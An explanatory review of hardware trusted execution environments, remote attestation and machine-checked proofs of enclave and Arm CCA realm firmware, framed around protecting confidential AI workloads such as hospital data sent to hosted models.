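# Verified trusted execution environments and attestation for confidential AI workloads

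## How a remote machine proves what software it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a computer. The operating system, the hypervisor (the program that runs several virtual machines on one computer) and the machine's operator should be unable to read or change its memory. In remote attestation, a computer with a TEE sends a distant party a signed statement of what software the TEE started with. This lets the distant party check that the isolation is on and that the intended program is inside the TEE. Providers of AI models have adopted TEEs and remote attestation because their customers send text to machines they never see.

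A hospital that wants a hosted language model to summarise patient notes can send them encrypted, but the server has to decrypt them to process them. On an ordinary cloud server, whoever controls the hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine. Other companies may also handle the data between the customer and the model provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routers through which many coding agents reach several model providers. Each router ends the customer's encrypted connection and opens a new one to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the reply and any passwords in them as plain text.

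An auditor who tests a company's model with private questions must give the company those questions and trust that the declared model answered them. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that scores grant proposals with a language model. The agency keeps the model and scoring rubric secret because applicants who knew them would tailor their proposals to them. An appeal board must still check that the declared model and rubric produced a disputed score. Bicakci argues that attestation can provide evidence of this, but no evidence that the score was fair.

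### Enclaves and confidential virtual machines

An enclave is a TEE that holds a single application or part of one, while a confidential VM is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Enclaves came to market first, and they require more work from the developer, who has to split a program into protected and unprotected parts.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which date from 2015, create enclaves. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) explains that the processor encrypts an enclave's memory and blocks access by the host application, the operating system and attached devices, all of which SGX treats as untrusted.

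AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) protects whole virtual machines on EPYC server processors. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* dates the first processors with this feature to 2021. SEV-SNP encrypts each machine's memory under a separate key and keeps a table of which machine owns each physical page, so the hypervisor can neither read a page nor replace it undetected. It treats the hypervisor, the host operating system, the cloud company's administrators and the other tenants as untrusted.

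Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) do the same job by moving the hypervisor's security-critical work into the TDX Module, a program that Intel signs. TDX does not require trust in the hypervisor, the host operating system, the boot firmware or peripheral devices.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) calls its confidential VMs realms. According to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2025), the host manages a realm's scheduling and memory but "cannot observe or modify" the instructions the realm executes. Firmware called the Realm Management Monitor (RMM) isolates realms from each other and from the hypervisor. CCA also protects realms from software in the Secure world, the protected area that Arm's older TrustZone technology created.

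None of the four promises that the service will stay up, since the operator can always switch the machine off. Users must also still trust the operator in some respects. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) point out in *AMD SEV-SNP* that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against that company's control of the hypervisor, but it relies on the company to refrain from invasive physical attacks on the running hardware. Commercial services require still more trust. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the confidential VMs sold in public clouds and found that every major provider kept control of critical parts of the trusted software, and that some intervened in attestation itself.

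Such dependencies are usually listed as the trusted computing base (TCB), meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. For TDX, Cheng and colleagues list the processor, the TDX Module and its loaders, the SGX enclaves that take part in attestation, and everything the customer runs inside the confidential VM. Intel publishes the TDX Module's source code, but a customer who has read it must still trust that Intel built the signed binary from that source. Xie and colleagues add the relying party's own program for checking reports, which is easy to forget.

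Based on figures in *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026), the operating system inside an Arm realm is nearly 800 times as large as the RMM. A flaw in the RMM endangers every realm on the machine, while one in the operating system endangers only one customer. Isolation firmware is the natural first target for mathematical proof because it is small and its flaws have wide consequences.

### Measured boot

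The vocabulary of attestation comes from *RFC 9334*, an architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues that the Internet Engineering Task Force published in January 2023. The machine being checked, called the Attester, produces Evidence about itself, and a Verifier appraises that Evidence. The relying party, a remote person or program, uses the Verifier's result to decide whether to trust the machine. An Endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware's ability to measure and sign. A Reference Value Provider, often the software's publisher, supplies the known-good measurements. One organisation may fill several of these roles. The hospital is a relying party and can run its own Verifier or hire one.

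Evidence begins with a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and configuration loaded into a TEE. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one byte of the file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

In measured boot, each program hashes, or "measures", the next one before starting it. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in a device's read-only memory measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can then measure an application. Nothing on the device measures the read-only code, which is called a root of trust, so the Verifier has to accept it on the manufacturer's endorsement.

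The hashes go into a register that starts at zero and changes only by this rule, in which || joins two strings end to end:

new = H(old || H(component))

The Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in ordinary computers, uses the same rule. Software can extend the chip's registers but cannot write to them directly. Arthur and Challener note in *Platform Configuration Registers* that no later program can remove an earlier measurement, because each extension is a one-way hash.

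A toy example with small numbers shows the effect. Each component has a hash between 0 and 996, and the combining step computes (31 × old + component hash) modulo 997, the remainder after division by 997. A bootloader, a kernel and the program that serves the AI model start in that order. On a second machine, somebody has altered one file in the kernel.

| Component | Hash, original machine | Register afterwards | Hash, altered machine | Register afterwards |
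|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Kernel | 87 | 895 | 530 | 341 |
| Model server | 655 | 484 | 655 | 259 |

The model server is identical on both machines, but the final values are 484 and 259 because the third step starts from the second step's result. The final value also depends on the loading order, so loading the original model server before the original kernel would give 575.

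The altered kernel measures the model server, so it can record a false hash at the third step, but it cannot undo the bootloader's record of the kernel itself. In the toy arithmetic, it could still repair the register by recording 880, which takes the value from 341 back to 484, and anyone can work out that number on paper. TDX and SEV-SNP use the hash function SHA-384, for which no such shortcut is known, and blind search would take on the order of 2^384 attempts. The final value shows that something differs but not what, so many systems also send a log of the separate hashes. The Verifier reapplies the rule to the log and checks that it gets the same final value.

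SEV-SNP measures a virtual machine's memory page by page as the machine loads. For each page, the AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same chip, hashes the previous digest together with the page's hash, address, type and access permissions. The same code loaded at a different address therefore gives a different measurement.

TDX has two kinds of register. One holds the launch measurement, which covers the virtual machine's own firmware and which the TDX Module freezes before the machine runs. Four more follow the update rule above and record what loads later. The software inside the virtual machine chooses which of these four to extend, so published accounts of their contents can differ. Cheng and colleagues put the start-up parameters in the same register as the kernel, while Eisoldt and colleagues put them in the next one. A relying party has to know the particular system's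 convention to interpret the values.

On SEV-SNP, a measurement typically includes only the virtual firmware, according to Eisoldt and colleagues, unless the cloud uses a modified start-up procedure that adds the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line. Even then, Asad and colleagues note, it excludes disks that the machine mounts later, code that it downloads, and any change while it runs. An AI model's weights usually arrive in one of these ways, so they are not measured unless the measured software hashes them itself.

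### The signed report

An attestation report, which Intel calls a quote, is a signed statement of measurements whose signature chains to a manufacturer's key. AMD's and Intel's formats contain much the same information.

| Content | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | One SHA-384 digest | One SHA-384 digest |
| Later measurements | None in the report itself | Four registers |
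| Data supplied by the software inside | 64 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Platform | Firmware and microcode versions, policy flags such as "debugging allowed" | Security versions of processor and TDX Module, hash of the module |
| Signing key | Specific to one chip and firmware version, or issued for one cloud provider | Held by Intel's Quoting Enclave |

Arm's equivalent combines a statement about the platform with one about the realm. The realm statement contains an initial measurement. FOSDEM's *Virtual Machine Attestation on Arm CCA* (2025) describes four further hashes in it for measurements at run time.

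TDX produces a signed report in two stages. The processor first makes a local report and protects it with a secret key that never leaves the chip, so only software on the same machine can check it. The Quoting Enclave, an SGX enclave written by Intel, checks the report and then signs it with a private key, so anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A second Intel enclave certifies the signing key, and Intel certifies the second enclave's key. On SEV-SNP, the Secure Processor signs the report directly with the chip's own key. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, which signs the certificate for the chip's key.

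That last AMD key depends on secrets fused into the silicon and on the firmware version. Updating a chip's firmware therefore changes its signing key, so a Verifier can reject the key of an old version with a known flaw. The scheme depends on the fused values staying secret. Asad and colleagues report that researchers extracted the seed of these keys from first-generation SEV-SNP processors by chaining several firmware flaws. The seed is enough to forge reports for any firmware version on those chips.

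### From report to decision

The exchange, as Cheng and colleagues lay it out for TDX, runs as follows. SEV-SNP differs mainly in who signs.

1. The relying party sends a nonce, which is a fresh random number.
2. Software inside the TEE requests a report and passes the nonce along in the 64-byte field.
3. The hardware, or the Quoting Enclave, signs the report, and the software returns it.
4. The Verifier follows the certificates from the signature up to the manufacturer's root key and checks that the manufacturer has revoked none of them.
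5. The Verifier checks the nonce, the firmware versions and the policy flags, and compares each measurement with its reference value.
6. The relying party decides, and only after a favourable decision does it send the patient notes, the audit questions or a decryption key.

The hypervisor starts the virtual machine and may start the wrong one, so much of the security depends on the customer checking the machine before entrusting anything to it. AMD describes attestation as delaying the judgement about trustworthiness and delegating it to the customer.

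The nonce shows that the signature is recent, which stops an operator from replaying an old report from an uncompromised machine. Birkholz and colleagues caution that the signed values may be much older than the signature, and a TEE that an attacker broke into after start-up will still report its original, clean launch measurement.

Reference values cause the most practical trouble. The easy method, which the FOSDEM talk gives first, is to start the virtual machine once and record the value, but this relies on the same machine that is being checked. A careful publisher therefore computes the value offline from the firmware, the kernel and the configuration. This is harder on Arm because no standard virtual machine exists, so somebody has to fix the order in which memory is set up and the exact tables that the firmware receives. An outsider who wants to connect the value to readable source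 code needs a reproducible build, which lets anyone turn the published source into the identical binary, and a timestamp inside one file is enough to prevent that.

In RFC 9334's passport model, the Attester obtains a result from a Verifier and shows it to any relying party that asks. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the Evidence and forwards it to a Verifier it chooses. In both models, a relying party that does not check the Evidence itself adds the Verifier to its TCB. If the cloud company supplies the Verifier, the customer is again trusting the party that the TEE was supposed to exclude.

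### Machine-checked proofs

Attestation identifies a program, but it does not show that the firmware isolates the program or that the exchange of messages resists a clever attacker. Testing can check these properties only in the cases somebody thought to try. A machine-checked proof is a mathematical argument written in a formal language so that a computer can check every step. Readers can skip the argument, but they still need to read the theorem, because the proof's value depends on which property the theorem states and how well its model matches the real hardware and program. The proof checker also has to be correct, so its designers try to keep its core small.

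Refinement is a proof that every behaviour of an implementation is allowed by its specification. A specification might treat the ownership of memory pages as a plain list of pages and owners, while the firmware stores it in tables several levels deep, with locks. The proof links the two with a relation R between a state c of the code and a state a of the specification. It shows that the starting states stand in the relation, and then that each step preserves it:

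if R(c, a) and the code can step from c to c′, then the specification can move from a to some a′ with R(c′, a′).

By induction, every run of the code matches a run of the specification. A refinement proof assumes that the specification and the formal model of the processor are correct and, if the proof stops at source code, that the compiler is too. It can also miss leaks of secrets. If the specification leaves a returned value open, code that returns another customer's key as that value still refines the specification.

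Secrecy therefore needs a property of its own. Noninterference is the property that changing one party's secrets changes nothing another party can observe. Its definition compares two runs. Write s ≈ t when an observer, say the hypervisor, sees no difference between states s and t. The system is noninterfering if, for all such states and every action x,

s ≈ t implies step(s, x) ≈ step(t, x).

If a system processes one patient's notes in one run and another's in a second, and the hypervisor does the same things in both, it must see the same things in both. Useful systems rarely meet this requirement exactly, because a server reveals at least that it sent a reply. Xie and colleagues therefore declare which leakage is permitted. For their router, this includes the length of a request, its timing and the number of tokens (the units of text that models process). They compare only pairs of secrets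 for which the permitted leakage is equal, and require that an attacker who sees the host's entire view can identify the secret inside with at most a negligible advantage over chance. All such results depend on how "see" is defined. If the definition leaves out the time a memory access takes, the secret may still leak through timing even though the theorem holds.

Model checking automatically searches a program's possible behaviours, often up to a bound, for violations of a property. *Verifying components of Arm(R) Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) gives an example from the RMM. One command moves a block of memory from the hypervisor's world into the Realm world, and its specification requires that after the command succeeds, the firmware's records show the block as delegated and as Realm memory. The model checker turns the code and the negation of this requirement into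 one large logical formula and searches for inputs that satisfy it. Any inputs it finds show how to trigger the bug. If it finds none, the requirement holds for every input within the bound, such as a maximum number of loop iterations. Applying this result to the real system assumes that the bound is large enough and that the engineers' simplified models of the hardware and surrounding code are accurate. Model checking takes far less human labour than a refinement proof.

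Symbolic protocol analysis is machine-checked reasoning about a protocol that assumes perfect cryptography and an attacker who controls the network. The attacker can intercept, delete, replay, take apart and recombine messages without limit, but can decrypt and sign only with keys they have. If the nonce is left out of the attestation exchange, a tool such as ProVerif or Tamarin can find the attack in which an old report passes for a new one. The analysis also assumes that the TEE keeps its keys secret and follows its part of the protocol, which refinement and noninterference proofs try to establish for the firmware.

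### The claims a relying party needs

Before the hospital sends its notes, six claims have to be true together. The manufacturer's signature is direct evidence for the first alone.

1. The hardware is genuine. The certificate chain supports this for as long as nobody has extracted a signing key.
2. The isolation firmware is correct. A report contains a version number or a hash of the firmware, and the reason to believe that this version keeps its tenants apart has to come from proofs, tests and the history of its flaws.
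3. The protocol is sound, so that no sequence of intercepted and replayed messages makes a bad machine pass for a good one.
4. The software is the expected software. The measurement has to match a reference value, and somebody has to have connected that value to source code and read the source.
5. The model is the expected model. A correctly measured server program will run whatever weights it is built to accept, and a cheaper or altered model may be among them.
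6. The connection ends inside the machine that produced the report. Otherwise an operator could keep one honest TEE, forward the hospital's nonce to it, return its flawless report, and receive the patient notes on a different computer. The usual remedy is for the TEE to put a hash of its connection key in the 64-byte field, where the signature covers it, and for the hospital to check that the same key secures the connection it is about to use.

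## The first enclaves with machine-checked proofs, 2014 to 2019

A matching hash identifies the program on the remote machine, but a hospital that has never studied the program still knows little about what it does. *Ironclad Apps* (Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, 2014) combined attestation with a proof about the attested software. The proof extends to the machine code, so a customer who recognises the hash also has a specification that every instruction on the machine obeys.

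The Ironclad stack consists of a verified kernel, drivers and cryptographic libraries, and four applications: a notary, a password hasher, a trusted counter for several users, and a database that adds noise to its answers to hide any one person's record. The notary puts documents into an order that nobody can dispute later by hashing each document together with the value of a counter, signing the result and raising the counter by one. To be sure that no two documents can get the same number, a customer reads Ironclad's specification, whereas with ordinary attestation they would have to read the code and trust the compiler.

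The team wrote its specifications and code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. A compiler turned the code into x86 assembly, and another tool checked the assembly against a low-level form of the specification. Nobody had to trust the compiler, because a wrong translation would have failed this check. *Scaling symbolic evaluation for automated verification of systems code with Serval* (Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues, 2019) puts the effort at three person-years, with 4.8 lines of proof per line of implementation. seL4, an earlier verified microkernel, took 11 person-years and 20 lines of proof per line, and its original proof went only as far as the C source code.

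Ironclad's users must still trust the specifications, the proof tools, the processor and its Trusted Platform Module, and must assume that nobody tampers with the hardware. They also can't run Linux or Windows on that machine, because an unverified operating system would control the application's memory. Enclave designs keep the ordinary operating system but treat it as a potential attacker.

### What an enclave platform has to guarantee

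In *A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves*, Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues (2017) defined what a customer needs from a platform with a hostile operating system. An enclave starts in a known state and reads inputs from memory that the attacker controls, so its expected behaviour is a set of runs, one for each possible sequence of inputs. A platform provides secure remote execution if every run of the enclave on the remote machine belongs to this set and the attacker sees only what a declared observation function allows. The attacker can still refuse to run the enclave.

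The definition splits into three properties that are easier to prove:

- **Secure measurement.** Two enclaves have the same measurement exactly when they start in the same state, and enclaves that start in the same state and receive the same inputs behave identically.
- **Integrity.** Take two runs of one enclave with the same inputs, and let the attacker do different things in each. The enclave's state and outputs must agree at every step.
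- **Confidentiality.** Take two enclaves with different secrets, and let the attacker do the same things to both. If the permitted observations agree, the attacker's own state must agree at every step.

A short pen-and-paper argument connects measurement, integrity and confidentiality to the definition. If the measurement matches, the remote program starts in the state the customer expects and responds correctly to inputs. Integrity means the attacker can influence the program only through its inputs, and confidentiality limits what the attacker learns.

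For measurement to be secure, the launch operation has to reject any enclave in which two private addresses point to the same physical memory. If it allowed this overlap, a write to one address would change the data at the other, and an attacker could build two enclaves with the same measurement but different behaviour.

Subramanyan and colleagues proved the three properties for an idealised machine, the Trusted Abstract Platform. It has registers, memory, a cache, a table of which enclave owns each physical address, and a few operations such as launch, enter, pause and attest. They then modelled two real designs, Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum, and proved that each refines the idealised machine against at least some attackers. Sanctum is a research processor that adds a little hardware to RISC-V, an open instruction set, and leaves most enclave management to a software monitor.

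The results depend on what the attacker can observe. A processor's cache is divided into sets, and a memory address determines which set holds its data. If an attacker's data shares a set with an enclave's, the attacker can detect when the enclave's data displaces their own, and so learn which addresses the enclave uses. Page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical ones, also record which pages the program has accessed.

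| Attacker observes | Confidentiality requires | Sanctum model | SGX model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory outside the enclave | Nothing further | Holds | Holds |
| Also whether that memory is in the cache | No cache set shared with the enclave | Holds | Fails, because enclaves share the last-level cache |
| Also the enclave's page mappings | Private page tables as well | Holds | Fails, because the operating system can read them |

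Refinement does not always preserve secrecy, but it preserves these three properties because they require the listed inputs to determine the result completely. The models and proofs total 9,085 lines, and a computer checks them in 260 seconds.

However, the theorems only apply to models. The SGX model follows Intel's programming manual, leaves out memory encryption and assumes that SGX computes measurements correctly. Intel had verified some models of its own, but *Komodo* (Ferraiuolo, Baumann and colleagues, 2017) found no formal link between those models and the processor. Intel had already patched at least one vulnerability in the processor.

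### Komodo's verified monitor

SGX manages enclaves in silicon and microcode, which outsiders cannot inspect. New features also tend to require new chips. Intel specified dynamic memory for enclaves in October 2014 but three years later had announced no processor that supported it. Ferraiuolo and colleagues argued that most of this machinery does not need to be in hardware. Their system, Komodo, relies on the hardware for isolated memory, protected modes in which to run the monitor and the enclaves, a root of trust for attestation, and random numbers. The monitor, a small program in Arm's Secure world, handles the rest of enclave management.

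This monitor keeps a database of the type and owner of every protected page. The operating system still chooses which pages an enclave gets, but it must send each request to the monitor, which checks it against the database. As the enclave grows, the monitor hashes the contents, address and permissions of each page and the starting point of each thread. When the operating system marks the enclave complete, the hash becomes its measurement and the enclave may run.

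The specification describes most requests as mathematical functions that take the database and the request's arguments and return an error code and a new database. An enclave's code is not known in advance, so for requests that run one, the specification assumes that the enclave could overwrite any register or page it can access. It also requires the monitor to set up the registers and page tables exactly as the database specifies before the enclave runs.

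Before starting the proof, the team wrote a short unverified monitor, with about 650 lines of C and 300 of assembly. The request that creates an enclave takes two free pages for different purposes. The monitor checked that both pages were free, but not that they were different pages. The team noticed this critical security bug only when they could not prove that the request kept the database consistent.

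The team also proved two versions of a noninterference theorem for the monitor's handling of requests. In the confidentiality version, the observer is a malicious operating system working with a malicious enclave. It sees the ordinary registers, all unprotected memory and the malicious enclave's own pages. In the integrity version, the observer is a trusted enclave, and the theorem shows that other software cannot interfere with its contents.

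Komodo's proof explicitly allows the operating system to learn why an enclave stopped, what value it returned, and which spare pages it took or gave back. An enclave can also reveal its own secrets by writing them to shared memory, which Komodo does not try to prevent. Proofs about the AI software inside a TEE came only in 2026.

The monitor has 2,710 lines of implementation and 18,655 lines of proof, or nearly seven lines of proof for each line of code. The trusted specification is longer than the implementation, at 4,446 lines, but it includes a reusable model of the Arm processor. The project took about two person-years, excluding a hash function the team inherited. Six person-months of that went into adding dynamic memory, the feature SGX users were still waiting for. Entering and leaving an enclave took 738 processor cycles, compared with a published figure of about 7,100 for SGX. The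 processors differ, and SGX also encrypts memory, but there is no evidence in this comparison that managing enclaves in software is slow.

Komodo was not yet a usable TEE. Its test machine, a Raspberry Pi 2, could neither isolate the protected memory nor attest to the monitor, and Ferraiuolo and colleagues concede that the prototype offers "no practical security". Its enclaves could prove their identity to each other but not to a remote customer, because the team had not built the enclave that would sign reports for outsiders. Running the verified code also revealed more bugs, all in parts that the proof assumed to be correct or did not fully specify. For example, the small program that prints the verified instructions as assembly text named the wrong register in some of them.

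### Serval and Keystone

Seven lines of proof per line of code is a lot to maintain for firmware that changes often. Nelson and colleagues built Serval to eliminate proof annotations from the code. A developer writes an interpreter for a processor's instruction set, much like an ordinary emulator, and Serval runs the interpreter on symbols instead of numbers.

One example is a tiny program that computes the sign of a number. It returns 1 for the input 42, but for the symbol X it returns an expression that equals −1 if X is below zero, 1 if X is above zero, and 0 otherwise. This expression covers every input, so a solver can compare it with the specification, as in model checking.

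The method works only if every loop has a bound, since otherwise the symbolic run never ends. Enclave monitors mostly meet this condition because each request does a limited amount of work. Serval can check the finished binary, so nobody has to trust the compiler, assembler or linker. Its RISC-V interpreter is 1,036 lines long, in addition to the framework's 1,244. The proofs still need some expert work. For example, if the address of the next instruction becomes symbolic, Serval has to consider every instruction in the program at every step, unless a developer tells it to treat each possible address separately. Without such help, none of the main proofs about the monitors finished.

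Nelson and colleagues moved Komodo to RISC-V and proved its isolation again. They started from the C prototype, so their version has neither attestation nor dynamic memory. They did the same for CertiKOS, a monitor that isolates processes, and found a leak. CertiKOS numbered new processes consecutively, so a new process could work out from its own number how many others its parent had already started. The original secrecy proof was valid but allowed this leak because its definition of secrecy did not cover what a parent reveals to a new child.

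Serval also found 18 new bugs in code that nobody had designed for verification: Keystone, an open-source enclave monitor for RISC-V, and the compilers that the Linux kernel uses for small programs loaded while it runs. The developers confirmed and fixed all 18. Slides for a talk on the project, *automated verification of systems software with serval*, list three bugs in Keystone. The Keystone work looked for bugs and did not prove the monitor correct.

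### Concurrency, real chips and timing

All these proofs assume that only one processor core runs the monitor. Komodo lets the operating system use several cores but confines itself and its enclaves to one, and Serval evaluates each request from start to finish with interrupts off. If a server ran the monitor on several cores at once, two requests could both find the same page free and assign it to different enclaves. Ferraiuolo and colleagues suggested a single lock around the whole monitor, which would keep their style of proof valid. The proofs about Arm's realm firmware, from 2022 on, dealt with concurrent code directly.

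The Trusted Abstract Platform also gives every physical address exactly one owner, so ten enclaves that run the same program need ten copies of it. Lee, Cheang and colleagues relaxed this rule in *Cerberus* (2022). One new operation freezes an enclave's memory, and another creates enclaves that read the frozen memory and keep their own changes private. To keep the proof manageable, each enclave may share memory from only one frozen enclave. They extended the abstract platform with these operations, proved that secure remote execution still holds, and built the design into Keystone.

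Proofs about a monitor also assume that the chip's isolation works, which can be a mistake. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues (2025) translated the security-relevant parts of the manuals for eight hardware platforms into a formal language and searched for ways around the protection. They found one in the ThunderX-1, a 48-core Arm server chip. Its memory controller has registers that mark regions of memory as open or closed to ordinary software, and ordinary software can write to those registers. An attacker can therefore mark a region that covers protected memory as open and then overwrite that memory, even if the monitor relying on the controller is fully verified. The vendor, Marvell, confirmed the flaw, found it in its current OCTEON processors too, and issued a fix for them.

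Fiedler and colleagues also proved that four configurations on three of the platforms do protect memory, provided that the manuals are accurate. The manual for the Raspberry Pi Pico 2 wrongly implied a similar hole; the real chip ignored the offending writes. The method would miss a flaw in a chip that its manual does not describe.

The theorems do not account for time. Komodo's proof treats two runs as equal if they leave the observer with the same registers and memory, even if one takes twice as long. The Trusted Abstract Platform models what is in the cache, but not how many cycles an instruction takes or how programs compete for other parts of the processor, both of which an attacker with a clock can exploit.

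Lau, Bourgeat and colleagues addressed this problem in *Specification and Verification of Strong Timing Isolation of Hardware Enclaves* (2024). Their specification models each enclave as running on a separate, air-gapped computer. In the real design, the enclaves share one chip, and the proof shows that this chip matches the separate computers cycle by cycle, so no enclave can affect another's timing. They had to prove only that the enclaves do not interfere with one another, not that the processor computes correctly, which made the proof much more manageable. The result covers a multicore RISC-V processor, described in enough detail to turn into a circuit. It does not carry over to the Intel and AMD processors in cloud servers, which are far more complex and whose circuit designs are not public.

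## Proofs about Arm CCA firmware, 2022 to 2024

Komodo's monitor ran on one core of a hobbyist computer. Arm planned a similar split between simple hardware and a small software monitor for server processors, where many cores run the monitor at once. Researchers at Columbia University and Arm verified an early version of Arm's monitor firmware before any chip supported the design.

*Design and Verification of the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) explains why CCA relies so heavily on firmware. Arm could have added a hardware table that names the owner of every physical page, as AMD did. Such a table needs so much data per page that it would slow address translation. Managing it also requires either a program more privileged than the hypervisor or complex new instructions. Those instructions would almost certainly have required microcode, the internal software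 with which Intel and AMD implement complex instructions, and Arm's architecture uses none. CCA's hardware therefore records only which of four "worlds" a page belongs to, and firmware does the rest.

### Four worlds and two tables

Arm processors have four privilege levels. Applications run at EL0, operating systems at EL1, hypervisors at EL2 and a single monitor at EL3. CCA also divides the machine into four worlds. The Non-secure world holds ordinary operating systems and the cloud company's hypervisor, and the Secure world holds the platform's security services. The Realm world holds the realms, with the RMM at EL2, where a hypervisor would normally run. The Root world holds the EL3 monitor, which switches the processor between the other three.

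Memory consists of 4 KB pages, which Arm calls granules, and each belongs to one world at a time. The granule protection table records which one. The hardware consults this table on every memory access, including accesses by devices that read and write memory directly, and applies these rules:

| Accessing software | Non-secure page | Secure page | Realm page | Root page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-secure world | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
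| Secure world | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Realm world | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Root world | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

These rules keep the hypervisor out of all realms, but they do not isolate realms from each other. The RMM provides that isolation with page tables, which translate each realm's apparent physical addresses into real ones. Each realm has a protected address range, which the RMM maps only to Realm pages. Outside this range, the hypervisor can share Non-secure pages with the realm, for example as network buffers.

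Only the EL3 monitor can change the granule protection table. The RMM keeps a separate granule status table, which records what each page is currently used for. The hardware never reads the status table, so the protection table can stay small and simple.

The hypervisor decides which realm runs and which pages it gets, and the RMM has no scheduler or memory pool. The hypervisor sends its decisions to the RMM as commands, of which the prototype had 19. For each command, the RMM checks that the pages involved are in the right state, then either performs one action or returns an error.

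### One page from delegation to reclaim

Suppose the hospital's realm needs more memory, and the hypervisor picks a free page, p.

| Hypervisor's request | The RMM's check | RMM's record afterwards | Protection table afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate p | p is not already delegated | Delegated | Realm |
| Make p a data page | p is delegated and unused | Data | Realm |
| Map p at an address in the realm | The page-table entry is empty | Data | Realm |
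| Unmap p and destroy the data | p is a data page | Delegated, filled with zeros | Realm |
| Undelegate p | The RMM is not using p | Undelegated | Non-secure |

During delegation, the RMM checks its own record and then calls the EL3 monitor. The monitor confirms that p is a Non-secure page and changes p's entry in the protection table. From then on, the hardware blocks the hypervisor from reading or writing p.

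Requiring a new data page to be delegated and unused prevents a double mapping. If the hypervisor offers p to a second realm that it controls, the RMM finds p recorded as Data and returns an error. Without this check, the second realm could read the patient notes through its own page table, and the hardware would not block the access because both realms are in the Realm world.

While a realm is being created, the hypervisor can also copy content into its pages. The RMM hashes the content and its address into the realm's initial measurement. Once the realm is active, this measurement is fixed. The hypervisor can then add pages only at unused addresses, and it cannot choose their content.

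The hypervisor may take p back at any time without the realm's consent. If the realm then uses the address, the processor passes control to the RMM, which stops the realm from continuing. The hypervisor cannot put a different page at that address without the realm's permission. The hospital can therefore lose its service, but its software never reads substituted data.

### A security property that allows reclaiming

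This freedom to reclaim memory violates noninterference, the property that the Komodo team proved. If two runs differ only in whether the hypervisor reclaims p, the realm continues in one and stops in the other. The hypervisor has affected the realm, so the theorem fails, even though no secret has leaked and no data has changed.

Li and colleagues therefore stated the property differently. Confidentiality means that only the realm can observe the changes it makes to its private data. Integrity means that the realm never observes a change to that data that it did not make, so an access either returns what the realm last stored or fails.

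They expressed both requirements by comparing the real system with an ideal machine, in which every realm has memory of its own that nothing else can reach, and every virtual processor has its own registers. Let M(p) be the content of physical page p, T_R(a) the page to which realm R's page table maps the protected address a, and E_R(a) the content at a in R's exclusive memory on the ideal machine. For private data, the proof shows that

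M(T_R(a)) = E_R(a)

holds when the machine boots and remains true after every step by the RMM, the hypervisor or a realm. The realm thus reads the same data on the shared machine as it would on the ideal one.

A double mapping would break the equation. Suppose T_R(a) and T_S(b) are both p, and realm R writes to a. The write changes M(p) and E_R(a) but not E_S(b), so the equation fails for realm S. The proof therefore needs an invariant that every data page belongs to exactly one pair of realm and address.

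A realm on a completely separate machine could not receive its initial software or send a reply, so the ideal machine has six rules for what may cross the boundary. One lets a realm copy each page of its initial content once from a special buffer. Another lets it use ordinary memory outside the protected range. The other four list the registers that a realm gives up when it hands control to the RMM, such as the seven that carry arguments to the hypervisor in a call.

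The ideal machine takes about 200 lines in Coq, the proof assistant that checked the argument. Li and colleagues say that a reader needs to trust only these lines and can ignore the 1,100-line specification of the firmware's behaviour, because the proof shows that the specification gives the same protection as the ideal machine. This makes the theorem much easier to read than Komodo's, whose trusted specification is far longer. However, the theorem applies to real processors only if Li and colleagues' 1,400-line model of the Arm machine matches them.

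### Many cores at once

The RMM's page tables form a tree with four levels, each table with its own lock. To map a page, a core goes down the tree hand over hand, taking the lock on the next table before it releases the previous one:

lock T0, read T0, lock T1, unlock T0, read T1, lock T2, unlock T1, read T2, lock T3, unlock T2, write T3, unlock T3

Other cores can work elsewhere in the same tree at the same time. Large realms need this concurrency for speed, but it makes the code hard to verify. Without locks, two cores that each take these 12 steps could interleave them in about 2.7 million orders. The locks rule out some of those orders, but real servers have far more than two cores.

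The proof rearranges steps to reduce the number of orders it must consider. Suppose core A takes a lock and core B then does something. B's action can't have needed that lock, so B could have acted just before A took it, with the same result. Likewise, if B acts just before A releases a lock, it could have acted just after the release instead. A read made under a lock can move earlier or later. Other cores' steps can therefore move out from between A's first four steps, which then behave as one indivisible step called "walk until level 1".

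At the end of this step, core A holds the lock on T1. Another core cannot destroy T1 without that lock, and it cannot overwrite T1 because the RMM creates a table only where none exists. The proof can therefore move other cores' later actions before the whole walk, and the same reasoning applies to levels 2 and 3. Once every page-table operation has been reduced to a single step, and only then, it is easy to prove that no page appears in two entries, since each operation fills an empty entry with an unused page and changes the page's state.

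#### Writes that arrive out of order

On Arm processors, two writes by one core may appear to other cores in reverse order. Locks hide this from code that uses them consistently, but in a few places in the RMM, cores share data without a common lock. One is the list of a realm's virtual processors, which has a counter. To destroy a virtual processor, the RMM clears its entry in the list and then lowers the counter. It destroys a realm only when the counter is zero.

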